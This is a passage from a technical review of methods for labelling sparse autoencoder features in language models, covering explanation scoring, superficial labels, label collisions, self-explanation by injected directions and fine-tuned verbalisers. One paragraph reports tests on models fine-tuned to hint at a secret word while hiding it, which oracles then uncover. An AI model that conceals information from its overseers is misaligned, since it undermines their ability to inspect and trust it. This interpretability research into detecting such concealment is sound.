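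An explanation can also score low because the reference label is poor. Li and colleagues read 100 explanations that the judge had scored 0. They attributed about 44% of these scores to poor reference labels, about 27% to ordinary mistakes by the model that wrote the explanations, and 11% to the judge. The rest involved features that fire too rarely to characterise well.

### Scoring a feature without an explanation

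A low score on any of these tests may mean that the explainer did a bad job or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. To separate the two, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, EleutherAI, 2025) proposes leaving out the written explanation. It counts a feature as interpretable if someone who has seen examples of it firing can recognise new ones, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

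Their main test is intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five short passages and tries to find the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength and have the activating tokens marked, while the intruder has random tokens marked. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other four passages came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can stand in for a person on this task.

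Intruder detection helps to interpret a label's score, though it can't show whether the label is right. If people can easily spot the intruder but the label does badly on detection, the problem is probably the label.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that takes less compute and needs no judge. It uses a small embedding model to measure whether a passage is closer to activating passages than to non-activating ones. Its scores correlated only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude's, probably because the embedding model compares whole passages and is affected little by which tokens are marked.

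In a variant of the intruder task, all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength from the other four. Llama-3.1-70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it was among the weakest activations and the other four were among the strongest. If most features had a single meaning and were either on or off, the model could only have guessed. Passages that activate a feature strongly therefore often differ in content from those that activate it weakly, which supports Zhang and Wang's case for testing whether an explanation predicts activation strength.

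## Why explanations inferred from examples can be superficial

A label can fit every activating example and still be wrong about the feature. If all the examples come from recipes, "cooking" describes them well, even if the feature fires only on the word "simmer". Meng and colleagues call such explanations superficial, and they give this and cost as their two reasons for explaining features from decoder directions rather than from examples.

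The argument rests on four premises:

1. The examples come from one corpus, and often only from the strongest activations.
2. Several descriptions fit the same few examples.
3. A language model that summarises the examples tends to choose a broad, familiar topic.
4. Common scores do not reliably penalise that choice.

If all four hold, a label can describe what the examples share, miss what the feature responds to, and still score well. There is evidence for each, although some of it concerns neurons rather than features, or human-written labels.

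### One corpus, one impression

The clearest evidence that an explanation can depend on the choice of corpus predates current work on SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They looked up the ten sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of the collections suggest clear but unrelated labels. Those from the question-and-answer site Quora ask about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages start with a date and report an event, and those from novels describe characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

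Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Across the four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

The annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's internal space, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything. The effect may be smaller for SAE features, which are learned in training and inactive on most text, but the usual pipeline still draws its examples from a single corpus.

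### From a narrow trigger to a broad topic

Bills and colleagues found a neuron that fires on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an explanation covering every "stop" scored well on Bills and colleagues' test, and warns that this kind of failure becomes more severe as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. In an SAE example from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" is labelled "belt".

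Some Neuronpedia labels also go beyond what their examples support. Meng and colleagues describe a feature that always activates most strongly on the word "forever", in varied contexts, but is labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Another feature peaks on "lively" and has a label about energetic social activities and atmospheres. Both labels are reasonable summaries of the passages, but they imply that the first feature also fires on "eternal" and the second on a description of a noisy party. The examples give no reason to expect either. He and colleagues found that the label "web development" was so broad that no text generated from it activated the feature.

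Researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) came across it by chance in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed 15 activating examples of a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to write similar text. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new text less likely to activate the feature. The model already had the examples, so an accurate label should not have made the results worse. After reading some of the output, the researchers attributed the drop to labels that were too general and imprecise.

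*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features that seem to represent reasoning really track it. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. This made 45% to 90% of the features fire significantly more, depending on the combination. These percentages are based on each feature's largest response across several ways of inserting the tokens, and they appear to include small effects.

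The researchers used a language model to test some of the remaining features. The model wrote text that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning passages in ways that kept the meaning but lowered the activation. None of the features they examined passed every test. The researchers had selected the features by comparing two kinds of text rather than by their written labels, so the result does not give an error rate for labels. But it shows that a theme can appear in nearly all of a feature's strongest examples without being what the feature responds to.

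The same paper gives a reason to expect this from SAEs. Reasoning differs from one passage to the next, so its traces in the model's activity spread over many directions, while a cue word such as "wait" adds roughly the same direction every time. The sparsity penalty increases with each direction the SAE uses, so representing the cue adds much less to the penalty than representing the varied traces of reasoning. In the researchers' simplified model, the share of these traces that the SAE retains falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. If real SAEs behave similarly, many features will track a narrow cue inside text that is obviously about something else.

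### Labels that score well anyway

Puri and colleagues designed FADE to show where a label and its feature come apart, which a single score can hide. It has four measures:

- **Clarity** is how well the feature's activations separate text written from the label from random text.
- **Responsiveness** is how well they separate natural passages that express the labelled concept from passages that don't.
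- **Purity** is how far the feature's strong activations are limited to that concept.
- **Faithfulness** is how much changing the feature's value makes the model produce the concept.

The "belt" label has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Text about belts in general doesn't activate the feature, but the natural passages that do activate it contain the word "belt", so a judge accepts them as matching the label. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of features with this profile among 1,000 random features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B's SAEs. They concluded that these labels are close to the right concept but imprecise.

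A high simulation score does little to rule out a superficial explanation. Puri and colleagues took a sample of existing descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores to the whole sample. The top 10% scored only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

Random negative passages make a test too easy to pass. One remedy is to choose harder ones. For the "don't stop" neuron, a useful test would include "bus stop" and "please stop here". Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not fire the feature. They report that these sentences expose biases in existing methods, and that existing explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They also propose splitting an explanation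 into components and refining it step by step through a branching search, which improved explanation quality.

### A hand check of 200 features

Before training SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues checked how reliable Neuronpedia's labels were. They read the strongest examples for 200 features chosen at random from a dictionary of about 262,000 for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 features (77.5%), the examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

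This is a problem for anyone who relies on those labels, but it is only partly evidence that they are superficial. The researchers judged each label against the strongest examples. They would have counted a label as accurate if it fit those examples but not the feature, so the check could not detect superficial labels in the strict sense. The 22 inaccurate labels did not even describe the examples correctly, which is easier than describing the feature.

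The numbers are also imprecise, since with 45 features, an observed rate of 51% is compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 65%. The sample came from one layer of one SAE, whose training method prioritises features near the start of the dictionary. Meng and colleagues noticed that good pairs of features and labels were more common there, but a random sample from the whole dictionary contains mostly later features, which training prioritises less.

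### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature correctly without identifying it, because it may also describe many others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens in 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a small open model. Experts had labelled these features by hand for a study of how features combine into circuits. They used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, across 18 layers and both models.

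McCann expresses the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one of *N* features takes log₂ *N* bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n more. On average, a label therefore supplies

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

bits, where the sum runs over the different labels and nₐ is the number of features with label a. Suppose eight features have four labels, each used twice. Identifying a feature takes three bits, of which the label supplies two. For the 722 features, identification takes 9.50 bits and the average label supplies 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

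The annotators knew some of the detail that is missing from the labels. Their notes on "plural nouns" features include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have notes that contain qualifiers such as "mostly" or "except". The labels average three words, which leaves little room for them.

The 70% figure may not hold for whole dictionaries. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or pronouns, so the collection contains many similar features. More than half of the reused labels also appear in several layers, and a model may represent the same thing in more than one layer. McCann accepts that some of this repetition may be harmless. However, the count treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, which understates the overlap. McCann expects machine-written labels to be reused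 even more often but did not measure them.

McCann also proves that detection scoring can miss collisions. Suppose two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test passages. The judge reads the same label and passages for both, so it gives the same answers. The correct answers are also the same, so both features get the same score. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the label distinguishes the two features.

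The proof relies heavily on its assumption that the two features fire on all the same text. If they did, no accurate account of what triggers them could tell them apart. If their firing patterns differ, detection can penalise a shared label, but only when the test includes passages that show the difference. For example, "plural nouns" would lose points as a label for a feature that fires only on plurals in algebra if the test included plurals from cookery and sport. Randomly chosen negatives may include too few such passages to affect the score much. McCann also argues that features with the same label usually have similar firing patterns, so their scores should be similar too.

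McCann's discrimination score makes this comparison directly. For a feature f, it first finds the k other features that fire on the most similar sets of passages. For each neighbour g, it draws pairs of passages, t⁺, which fires f but not g, and t⁻, which fires g but not f. A judge reads f's label and estimates how likely f is to fire on each. The score is

S = average over neighbours of the share of pairs with J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)

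where J is the judge's estimate. Suppose f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in biology. The label "plural nouns" fits "polynomials" and "enzymes" equally well, so the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

McCann estimates that this score, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. An alternative that takes less compute divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A "plural nouns" label that scored 0.95 would drop to about 0.009. This penalty is crude because an explainer could avoid it by writing "nouns in the plural" for one feature and "plural nouns" for another. McCann proposes both scores without testing either on machine-written labels.

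### Are the examples outside the feature?

The encoder determines when a feature fires, so a complete record of the feature's activations would establish what triggers it, but its decoder direction would not. Calling examples "superficial" is therefore misleading for claims about what triggers a feature, because the word suggests that they are outward signs of something hidden.

However, the explainer sees only a few dozen passages from that record, usually ones on which the feature fires. These don't show how reliably the feature fires on similar texts, which Tian and colleagues measured. They had a language model write ten new texts like each feature's examples and counted how many fired the feature, a measure they call sensitivity. They tested features from a roughly million-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 tested features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test,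 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

People compared 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which were which, and rated 79% of the new texts "indistinguishable". Genuine activating texts got that rating 83% of the time. Either these features respond to something that readers can't see in the examples, or they fire on an arbitrary part of their topic. In both cases, a label such as "harmful requests" covers texts that don't activate the feature.

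The problem affected only 6% of the high-scoring features. But Tian and colleagues had started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, leaving out those that fired rarely or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. They note that this selection may favour simpler features.

The reply also covers only the trigger claim and not the effect claim, although output-centric descriptions can supply evidence for that without a verbaliser.

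### Incoherent examples and bad features

The 155 features with no coherent pattern may be poor features rather than good ones that the pipeline failed to explain. If so, any fluent label for them would be misleading, whichever method produced it.

Some SAE features seem to be accidents of training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the same GPT-2 activity from different random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most worsened the model's text predictions had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

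The researchers trace this to a few extremely large values in the model's activity, which put about 97% of its variation along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from one feature or from many different combinations, and its training objective doesn't favour any of these options, so each run learns its own combination. The leftover parts of these features cancel out. Removing one feature disrupts this cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes the feature look important. A label for such a feature would describe something particular to one training run.

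But this mechanism cannot explain most of the 155. Such features made up only about 1% of each dictionary. In the two Gemma-2 models that Delisle and Tan tested, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

A feature can also be meaningful when its examples are incoherent. The female-pronoun feature that EleutherAI found had no pattern in its examples but a clear effect on the output. Checking what a feature promotes can therefore reveal the meaning of some of these features, but it is not known how many of the 155 this would explain.

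A verbaliser has the same difficulty, because it will produce a fluent phrase even for a meaningless direction. Meng and colleagues used only features with coherent examples for training and for measuring reference agreement, so their main results don't measure how well a verbaliser handles other features.

### Can better sampling and testing cure it?

Much of the problem comes from how the pipeline uses examples. Puri and colleagues wrote new labels for Gemma-2-2B features. They still used the examples that activate each feature most strongly, but with a better prompt and text prepared differently. The table compares their labels' average scores with those of Neuronpedia's labels.

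| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | about 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Puri and colleagues | about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Neuronpedia | about 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The new labels scored higher on all three measures. Part of the gain may come from fitting the test, because Puri and colleagues used FADE to refine their prompt. Other changes helped less. Using 50 activating examples instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60, and adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised it from 0.53 to 0.61. Clarity was lower in the larger dictionary for both sets of labels, which fits the warning that more specific features are harder to describe.

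Active testing goes further because it produces the missing negative cases, as Han and colleagues did with SAGE. In the work on reasoning features, a language model also found counterexamples that undermined the obvious label. For claims about what triggers a feature, superficiality is therefore a strong objection to summarising examples in a single pass, but a much weaker one to methods that also test the summary.

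Testing still depends on a person or model proposing the right explanation. If people can't tell the texts that activate a feature from similar texts that don't, it may not be obvious what to test next. The feature's decoder direction could in principle supply a new hypothesis. However, SAEVerbalizer learned how to describe directions from Neuronpedia labels, and Meng and colleagues warn that it may have inherited errors in those labels.

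## Asking an untrained model what an injected direction means

A decoder direction is a vector in the subject model's residual stream, so the model can help interpret it without activating examples or existing labels. Researchers can convert the direction into a list of tokens, or inject it into a prompt and ask the model what it means.

### Turning a direction into tokens

The simplest approach, which VocabProj also takes, is to treat the direction as the model's final activation and see which tokens it favours. Researchers first used this method, called the logit lens, on ordinary activations partway through a model. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) applied it to SAE features and characterised each feature by the shape of its distribution of token scores.

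Liu and Deng extended this to describe features from weights alone. They list the tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes, and multiply its encoder direction by the embedding matrix to find the tokens that should make it fire. They call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

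About a quarter of features in the two Gemma-2 models studied meet the cutoffs on the decoder side. That figure depends heavily on the cutoffs, which have no natural value. For Gemma-2-9B, it falls from 51% with the loosest cutoffs tried to 10% with the strictest.

The pattern across layers is more stable. In Gemma, features pass most often near the beginning and end of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no decoder lists pass in the early layers, but more than half do in the last. Encoder lists pass often in the early layers and hardly ever after the first third of the model. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama has separate ones. An early Llama feature can therefore respond to a specific word even though its decoder direction gives a meaningless list.

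Liu and Deng also tested whether the lists predict real effects. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature of similar size that fired at the same place changed that token's score by 0.02 to 0.13. This supports the claim that the lists predict real effects, but the comparison favours that claim because there was no particular reason to expect the second feature to affect that token.

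A feature that fails these tests may still have a meaning. The spelling criterion counts against features that promote related but differently spelled words, and features that redirect attention may not promote any particular tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) makes a similar point about function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. These vectors can steer a model in ways that the logit lens does not reveal.

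### Patchscopes and SelfIE

If researchers inject a vector at an early layer instead of reading it at the end, the model can describe it in sentences. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general procedure for this:

1. Run a model on some text and take the activity at one token position and layer.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
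3. Run a model on this prompt, and replace the activity at the placeholder with the vector from step 1.
4. Let the model continue writing.

The two models can differ, but if they do, the vector may first need to be transformed. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes into the last layer, where only the unembedding remains.

One example traces how Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The researchers took the activity vector at the last token from successive layers and asked for a description of each. The vectors from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales. The vector from layer 5 produced a description of the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales, and the one from layer 6 described Diana herself.

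Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried to extract facts, such as a country's currency, from the model's activations at the country's name. Their method was significantly more accurate than a trained classifier on six of 12 such tasks and worse on one. The scoring helped their method, since an answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens for any choice of injection layer.

A correct answer doesn't show that the vector contained the fact, because the layers after the injection can add information. A vector that only identifies Japan could still lead the model to write "yen".

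Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method and addressed a related problem, which is that a model tends to keep writing once it has started. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the vector. They give each token t a relevancy score:

relevancy(t) = P(t | earlier text, vector injected) − P(t | earlier text, no injection)

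Once the model has written "Mount Everest", it may be about as likely to mention tourists with or without the vector, so the words about tourists score near zero.

The SelfIE paper tested the method on descriptions of events in a text-based game, using LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. The model was given the injected activity from an object's last mention and asked to choose between two possible states of the object, such as open or closed. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer the activity came from. A classifier trained on 100 examples did about as well.

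### Asking what a feature means

Patchscopes and SelfIE interpret activity from real text, and that activity combines many features. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the same technique to individual SAE features, mainly in Gemma 2B. They asked the model for the meaning of the word "X" and began its answer with "The meaning of the word 'X' is", followed by an opening quotation mark. At layer 2, they replaced the residual stream at each X with the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a number called the scale. The model then completed the sentence.

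The answer depends heavily on the scale. If it is too low, the model gives contradictory answers. If it is too high, the answers become generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale differs between features, and for most of them only a narrow range works.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie et al., 2026) gives the example of a Llama feature that fires on code that handles events, such as a function that runs when a user clicks a button. An untrained model described the feature as a small hill at scale 1, a device that detects and reports events at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. All three answers are fluent, so a reader can't tell from the wording that two of them are unrelated to the feature.

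Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a way to choose the scale without knowing the right answer. Their first measure, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the layer 16 residual stream at the last token of the prompt. It shows whether the injected direction has reached the position from which the model begins its answer. However, it keeps rising with the scale even after the answers have become generic.

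They therefore added the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Entropy is low when the model strongly prefers one way to begin and high when many seem about equally likely. It often dips at scales between 30 and 50, where the best explanations tend to be, and rises as the answers become generic. But its lowest value is usually at smaller scales, sometimes at zero, where there is no feature to explain. The researchers put the two measures on a comparable range and combined them:

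score = α × self-similarity − (1 − α) × entropy

The combined score ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either measure did alone. The weight α was not tuned extensively.

### A direction on its own

Models aren't trained on bare directions, so it is not obvious that they should be able to interpret one. The best explanation is that all the layers use the same residual stream. Chen, Vondrick and Mao suggest that this gives the layers a shared representation, so a vector taken from one layer still makes sense at another. The prompt probably helps too, because a model normally finds information about a word at that word's position and may therefore treat the injected direction as the meaning of an unfamiliar word.

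Self-explanation injects a direction on its own, which is very different from the activity the model normally processes. That activity also includes the other active features, the SAE's constant offset and, as Liu and Deng point out, a part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Normalisation makes the difference larger. Each layer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before using it. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 3, and everything else adds up to a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total has length 5, so after it is rescaled to length 1, the feature's contribution has length 0.6. If the feature is alone, its contribution has length 1 after rescaling, whatever its original length.

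This suggests why the scale matters. The first computation after the injection receives the same rescaled vector at scale 5 as at scale 50, but each layer then adds its output to the vector as it was before rescaling. An output of length 10 would outweigh a direction of length 5, so at low scales the direction is soon lost. The same output would barely change a direction of length 200, so at high scales later layers keep receiving almost the same raw direction, with little of the processing that a real word would have had by then. This fits the wrong answers at low scales and the generic ones at high scales, but it is an inference from the architecture, not an experimental result.

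Later methods deal with the problem in training. Meng and colleagues scaled the injected direction according to the size of the activity already at that position. Pepper and colleagues trained a small transformation of the direction and left the model unchanged. Adding one learned vector, the same for every feature, accounted for about 85% of the reduction in prediction error. That vector may partly supply the missing context, but it also leads the model to write in the style of the training labels. When injected without any feature, it produces generic descriptions in that style.

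### Comparison with Neuronpedia's labels

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared their explanations with Neuronpedia's labels for half of the features in an SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2B. They generated 32 explanations for each feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and left out cases where self-similarity stayed low at every scale. They used Llama 70B to judge whether the explanations agreed with the label. By this measure, the explanations agreed for about 51% of features using all 32, and for about 54% using only the three with the best combined scores.

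The researchers then read 100 cases in which the judge had found no agreement. They graded each case twice, using a stricter standard and a looser one that accepted self-explanations giving the broader meaning of a concept.

| Verdict on the 100 cases | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the Neuronpedia label is right | 9 | 21 |
| Both are right | 30 | 29 |
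| Both are right, but the right self-explanation is not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-explanation was right in 68 cases and the labels in 44 by the lenient standard, but by the strict standard they were right in 59 and 60. Self-explanation therefore did better only if a broader meaning counts as correct. In more than a third of the cases, both were right and the judge had missed it, so the 51% understates how often the methods agree.

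The comparison also favoured self-explanation because GPT-3.5 had written the Neuronpedia labels from only a few of the strongest examples and made one attempt at each feature, while self-explanation made many. Kharlapenko and colleagues were not confident that people should prefer their method to summarising examples, but their results show that a small model with no extra training can often produce a correct statement about its own features.

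The two standards differ because of features like one that fires most strongly on the word "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. The Neuronpedia label identifies the word, while the self-explanations describe its meaning. Someone reading only the self-explanations might expect the feature to fire equally on any word with that meaning.

Features that respond to spelling are harder still to explain. One fires only on words that begin with "Char". The model sometimes described it as a gift, apparently from "charity", or as something beautiful or charming. A reader could not work out the spelling pattern from those answers. The researchers had some success with a second prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. This can recover the token itself, so it complements the question about meaning.

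Low self-similarity at every scale is a useful but unreliable sign that an explanation has failed. A feature related to the strings "Sara" and "trace" had high self-similarity, yet neither prompt explained it correctly. Another feature had low self-similarity although both prompts captured part of its meaning. Typical values also differ between layers, so each layer needs its own threshold.

### Asking a model what it sees

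*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) extends the idea to models that accept images, in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors that a language model takes as input. The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B.

This method explains a feature by giving the model a plain white image, adding the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, at every position in one layer of the encoder, and asking the language model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence. The method for text features replaces the existing activity, whereas this one adds the direction to it, although activity from a white image is also unusual.

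They compared this with showing the model the five images that most activate the feature, with either a heatmap over the active areas or a mask over everything else. A combined method shows the same images and amplifies the feature while the model processes them.

In the main test, an image generator drew pictures from each explanation. The score (AUROC) is the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so an uninformative explanation should score about 0.5. The table gives results for features from the middle layer of each encoder.

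| What the model saw | Gemma 3 | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| White image, feature amplified | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with masks | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top images with masks, feature amplified | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Top images with heatmaps, feature amplified | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The direction alone gave the weakest explanations, but using it with the images gave better explanations than the images alone. The methods' scores were much closer on a test of whether the explanation picks out the right region of an image. For Gemma 3, the average overlap with the region where the feature fires was 0.211 for the white image and 0.198 to 0.216 for the others.

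A control experiment shows that the explanations depend on the feature. For 1,000 Gemma features, the white-image method scored 0.691. Injecting random directions of the same size instead lowered the score to 0.439. The control is needed because a model may describe something even when there is nothing to see. Given the white image with no feature amplified, the largest Gemma 3 model described a stylised bird in flight, while two smaller ones correctly described a blank white space.

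Amplifying a feature can also correct a mistake that comes from its examples. One feature's top images showed birds perched among blossoms, and the model described the feature as a bird on a branch. When the feature was amplified on the white image, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 Gemma features for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In 125 of them, the white-image explanation described a background and the heatmap explanation described an animal. The number fell to 23 when the heatmaps were replaced with masks, which hide the parts of the image where the feature is inactive. Most of these mistakes therefore seem to come from letting the explainer see the whole picture. Amplifying the feature while also showing the heatmaps reduced the number only from 125 to 116.

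## Fine-tuning a model on features that already have labels

A model that has not been fine-tuned has trouble describing injected vectors, partly because its training included none. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can supply examples. Researchers inject a vector whose meaning they know and adjust the model's weights to make the known description more probable. After thousands of examples, the model should be able to describe vectors that nobody has labelled. The method needs many vectors with known meanings, which can come from text that researchers control or from features that already have labels.

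### Models that answer questions about activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task of answering, in ordinary language, open-ended questions about a model's activations. They fine-tuned a language model to do this using controlled text. In a typical example, the subject model is told to talk like a pirate. The fine-tuned model receives activations from the conversation and has to answer a question such as what tone the assistant uses. The instruction determines the right answer, so it is known in advance.

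*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that this training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, in which a model must interpret input unlike anything it was trained on. It lists generalising to new cases as a remaining difficulty.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained on a wider range of tasks. They kept the questions about instructions and added yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the model to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage the activity came from, a task that needs no labels. The full mixture had about a million examples.

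One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle's training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, and the word did not appear in the text.

Activation Oracles often guess wrong, and they give an answer even when they have little evidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly blame the LatentQA questions. Many are about details of a prompt that the activity may not contain, so training on them may reward guessing. Replacing these questions raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, and their other changes raised it to 0.435.

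As a simple safeguard on the secret-word task, they also sampled ten answers to each question and kept one only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried training an oracle on SAE features. They took about 45,000 features from three layers of Qwen3-8B, with labels from an automatic pipeline that used GPT-5 mini, and kept only labels with a detection score above 80%. The oracle became much better at describing features, but it did not outperform the GPT-5 mini baseline. The training also barely improved its performance on other tasks, so they left the SAE data out of their final training mixture.

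Those other tasks don't matter to someone who only wants labels for SAE features. Li and colleagues had already fine-tuned models on Neuronpedia's labels, and Meng and colleagues built SAEVerbalizer solely to produce such labels.

### Choosing labels to learn from

SAEVerbalizer is trained on Neuronpedia labels. Meng and colleagues checked 200 features by hand and found that few had both coherent examples and an accurate label, so they used a judge model, Qwen3-30B, to filter the labels in two rounds.

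For each feature, the judge reads the label and up to 12 of the passages that activate the feature most strongly. It decides whether the label fits each passage, then rates how consistent the passages are and how specific the label is, each from 1 to 5. It is told to judge the token on which the feature fires most strongly, not the topic of the passage. Vague labels such as "sentence endings" normally get at most 2 for specificity.

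A feature passes the first round if both scores are at least 3 and the label fits at least 75% of the passages. The second round uses up to eight passages and has two possible standards:

- The training standard requires both scores to be at least 4 and the label to fit at least 87.5% of the passages, or seven out of eight.
- The gold standard requires both scores to be 5, with the same share of passages.

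The filter was selective. In the dictionary for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, at least 50,200 of about 262,000 features (19%) met the training standard. In the layer 31 dictionary, which the researchers had checked by hand, fewer than 26,200 (10%) did.

Meng and colleagues read 50 of the pairs that passed and found them generally sound. But the judge is given only the strongest examples, so the filter can't detect a label that fits those examples but is wrong about the rest of what the feature responds to.

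### Injecting the direction

The verbaliser starts as an ordinary Gemma 3 chat model, which Meng and colleagues call the backbone. Its prompt, which is the same for every feature, tells the model to expect an intervention in its hidden states and ends with "The target concept is:". The prompt includes no activating examples, so only the decoder direction differs between features.

The researchers add the direction at the last four tokens of the prompt, which belong to the marker that opens the model's turn. At each of these positions, the activity h becomes

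h′ = h + α n v/‖v‖

where v is the decoder direction, ‖v‖ is its length, n is the average length of the activity vectors at the four positions, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2.

Suppose the four activity vectors have lengths 40, 45, 55 and 60, so n is 50. Dividing v by its length gives a vector of length 1, and multiplying that by 0.2 × 50 gives one of length 10. A direction of length 0.5 is therefore scaled up by a factor of 20 and a direction of length 4 by a factor of 2.5, so the vector added at every position has length 10 in both cases.

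Unlike the self-explanation method of Kharlapenko and colleagues, SAEVerbalizer uses one fixed strength for every feature, and the model learns to work with it. It also adds the feature's vector to the existing activity instead of replacing that activity. If the added vector has length 10 and is at right angles to activity of length 50, the total has length √(50² + 10²), or about 51, so most of the original activity at that position remains.

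The layers up to and including the injection layer stay frozen during training because a decoder direction has its meaning relative to the activations they produce. If their weights changed, the same vector might mean something else. Training updates the later layers, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

The training objective is to make the Neuronpedia label y more probable, one token at a time:

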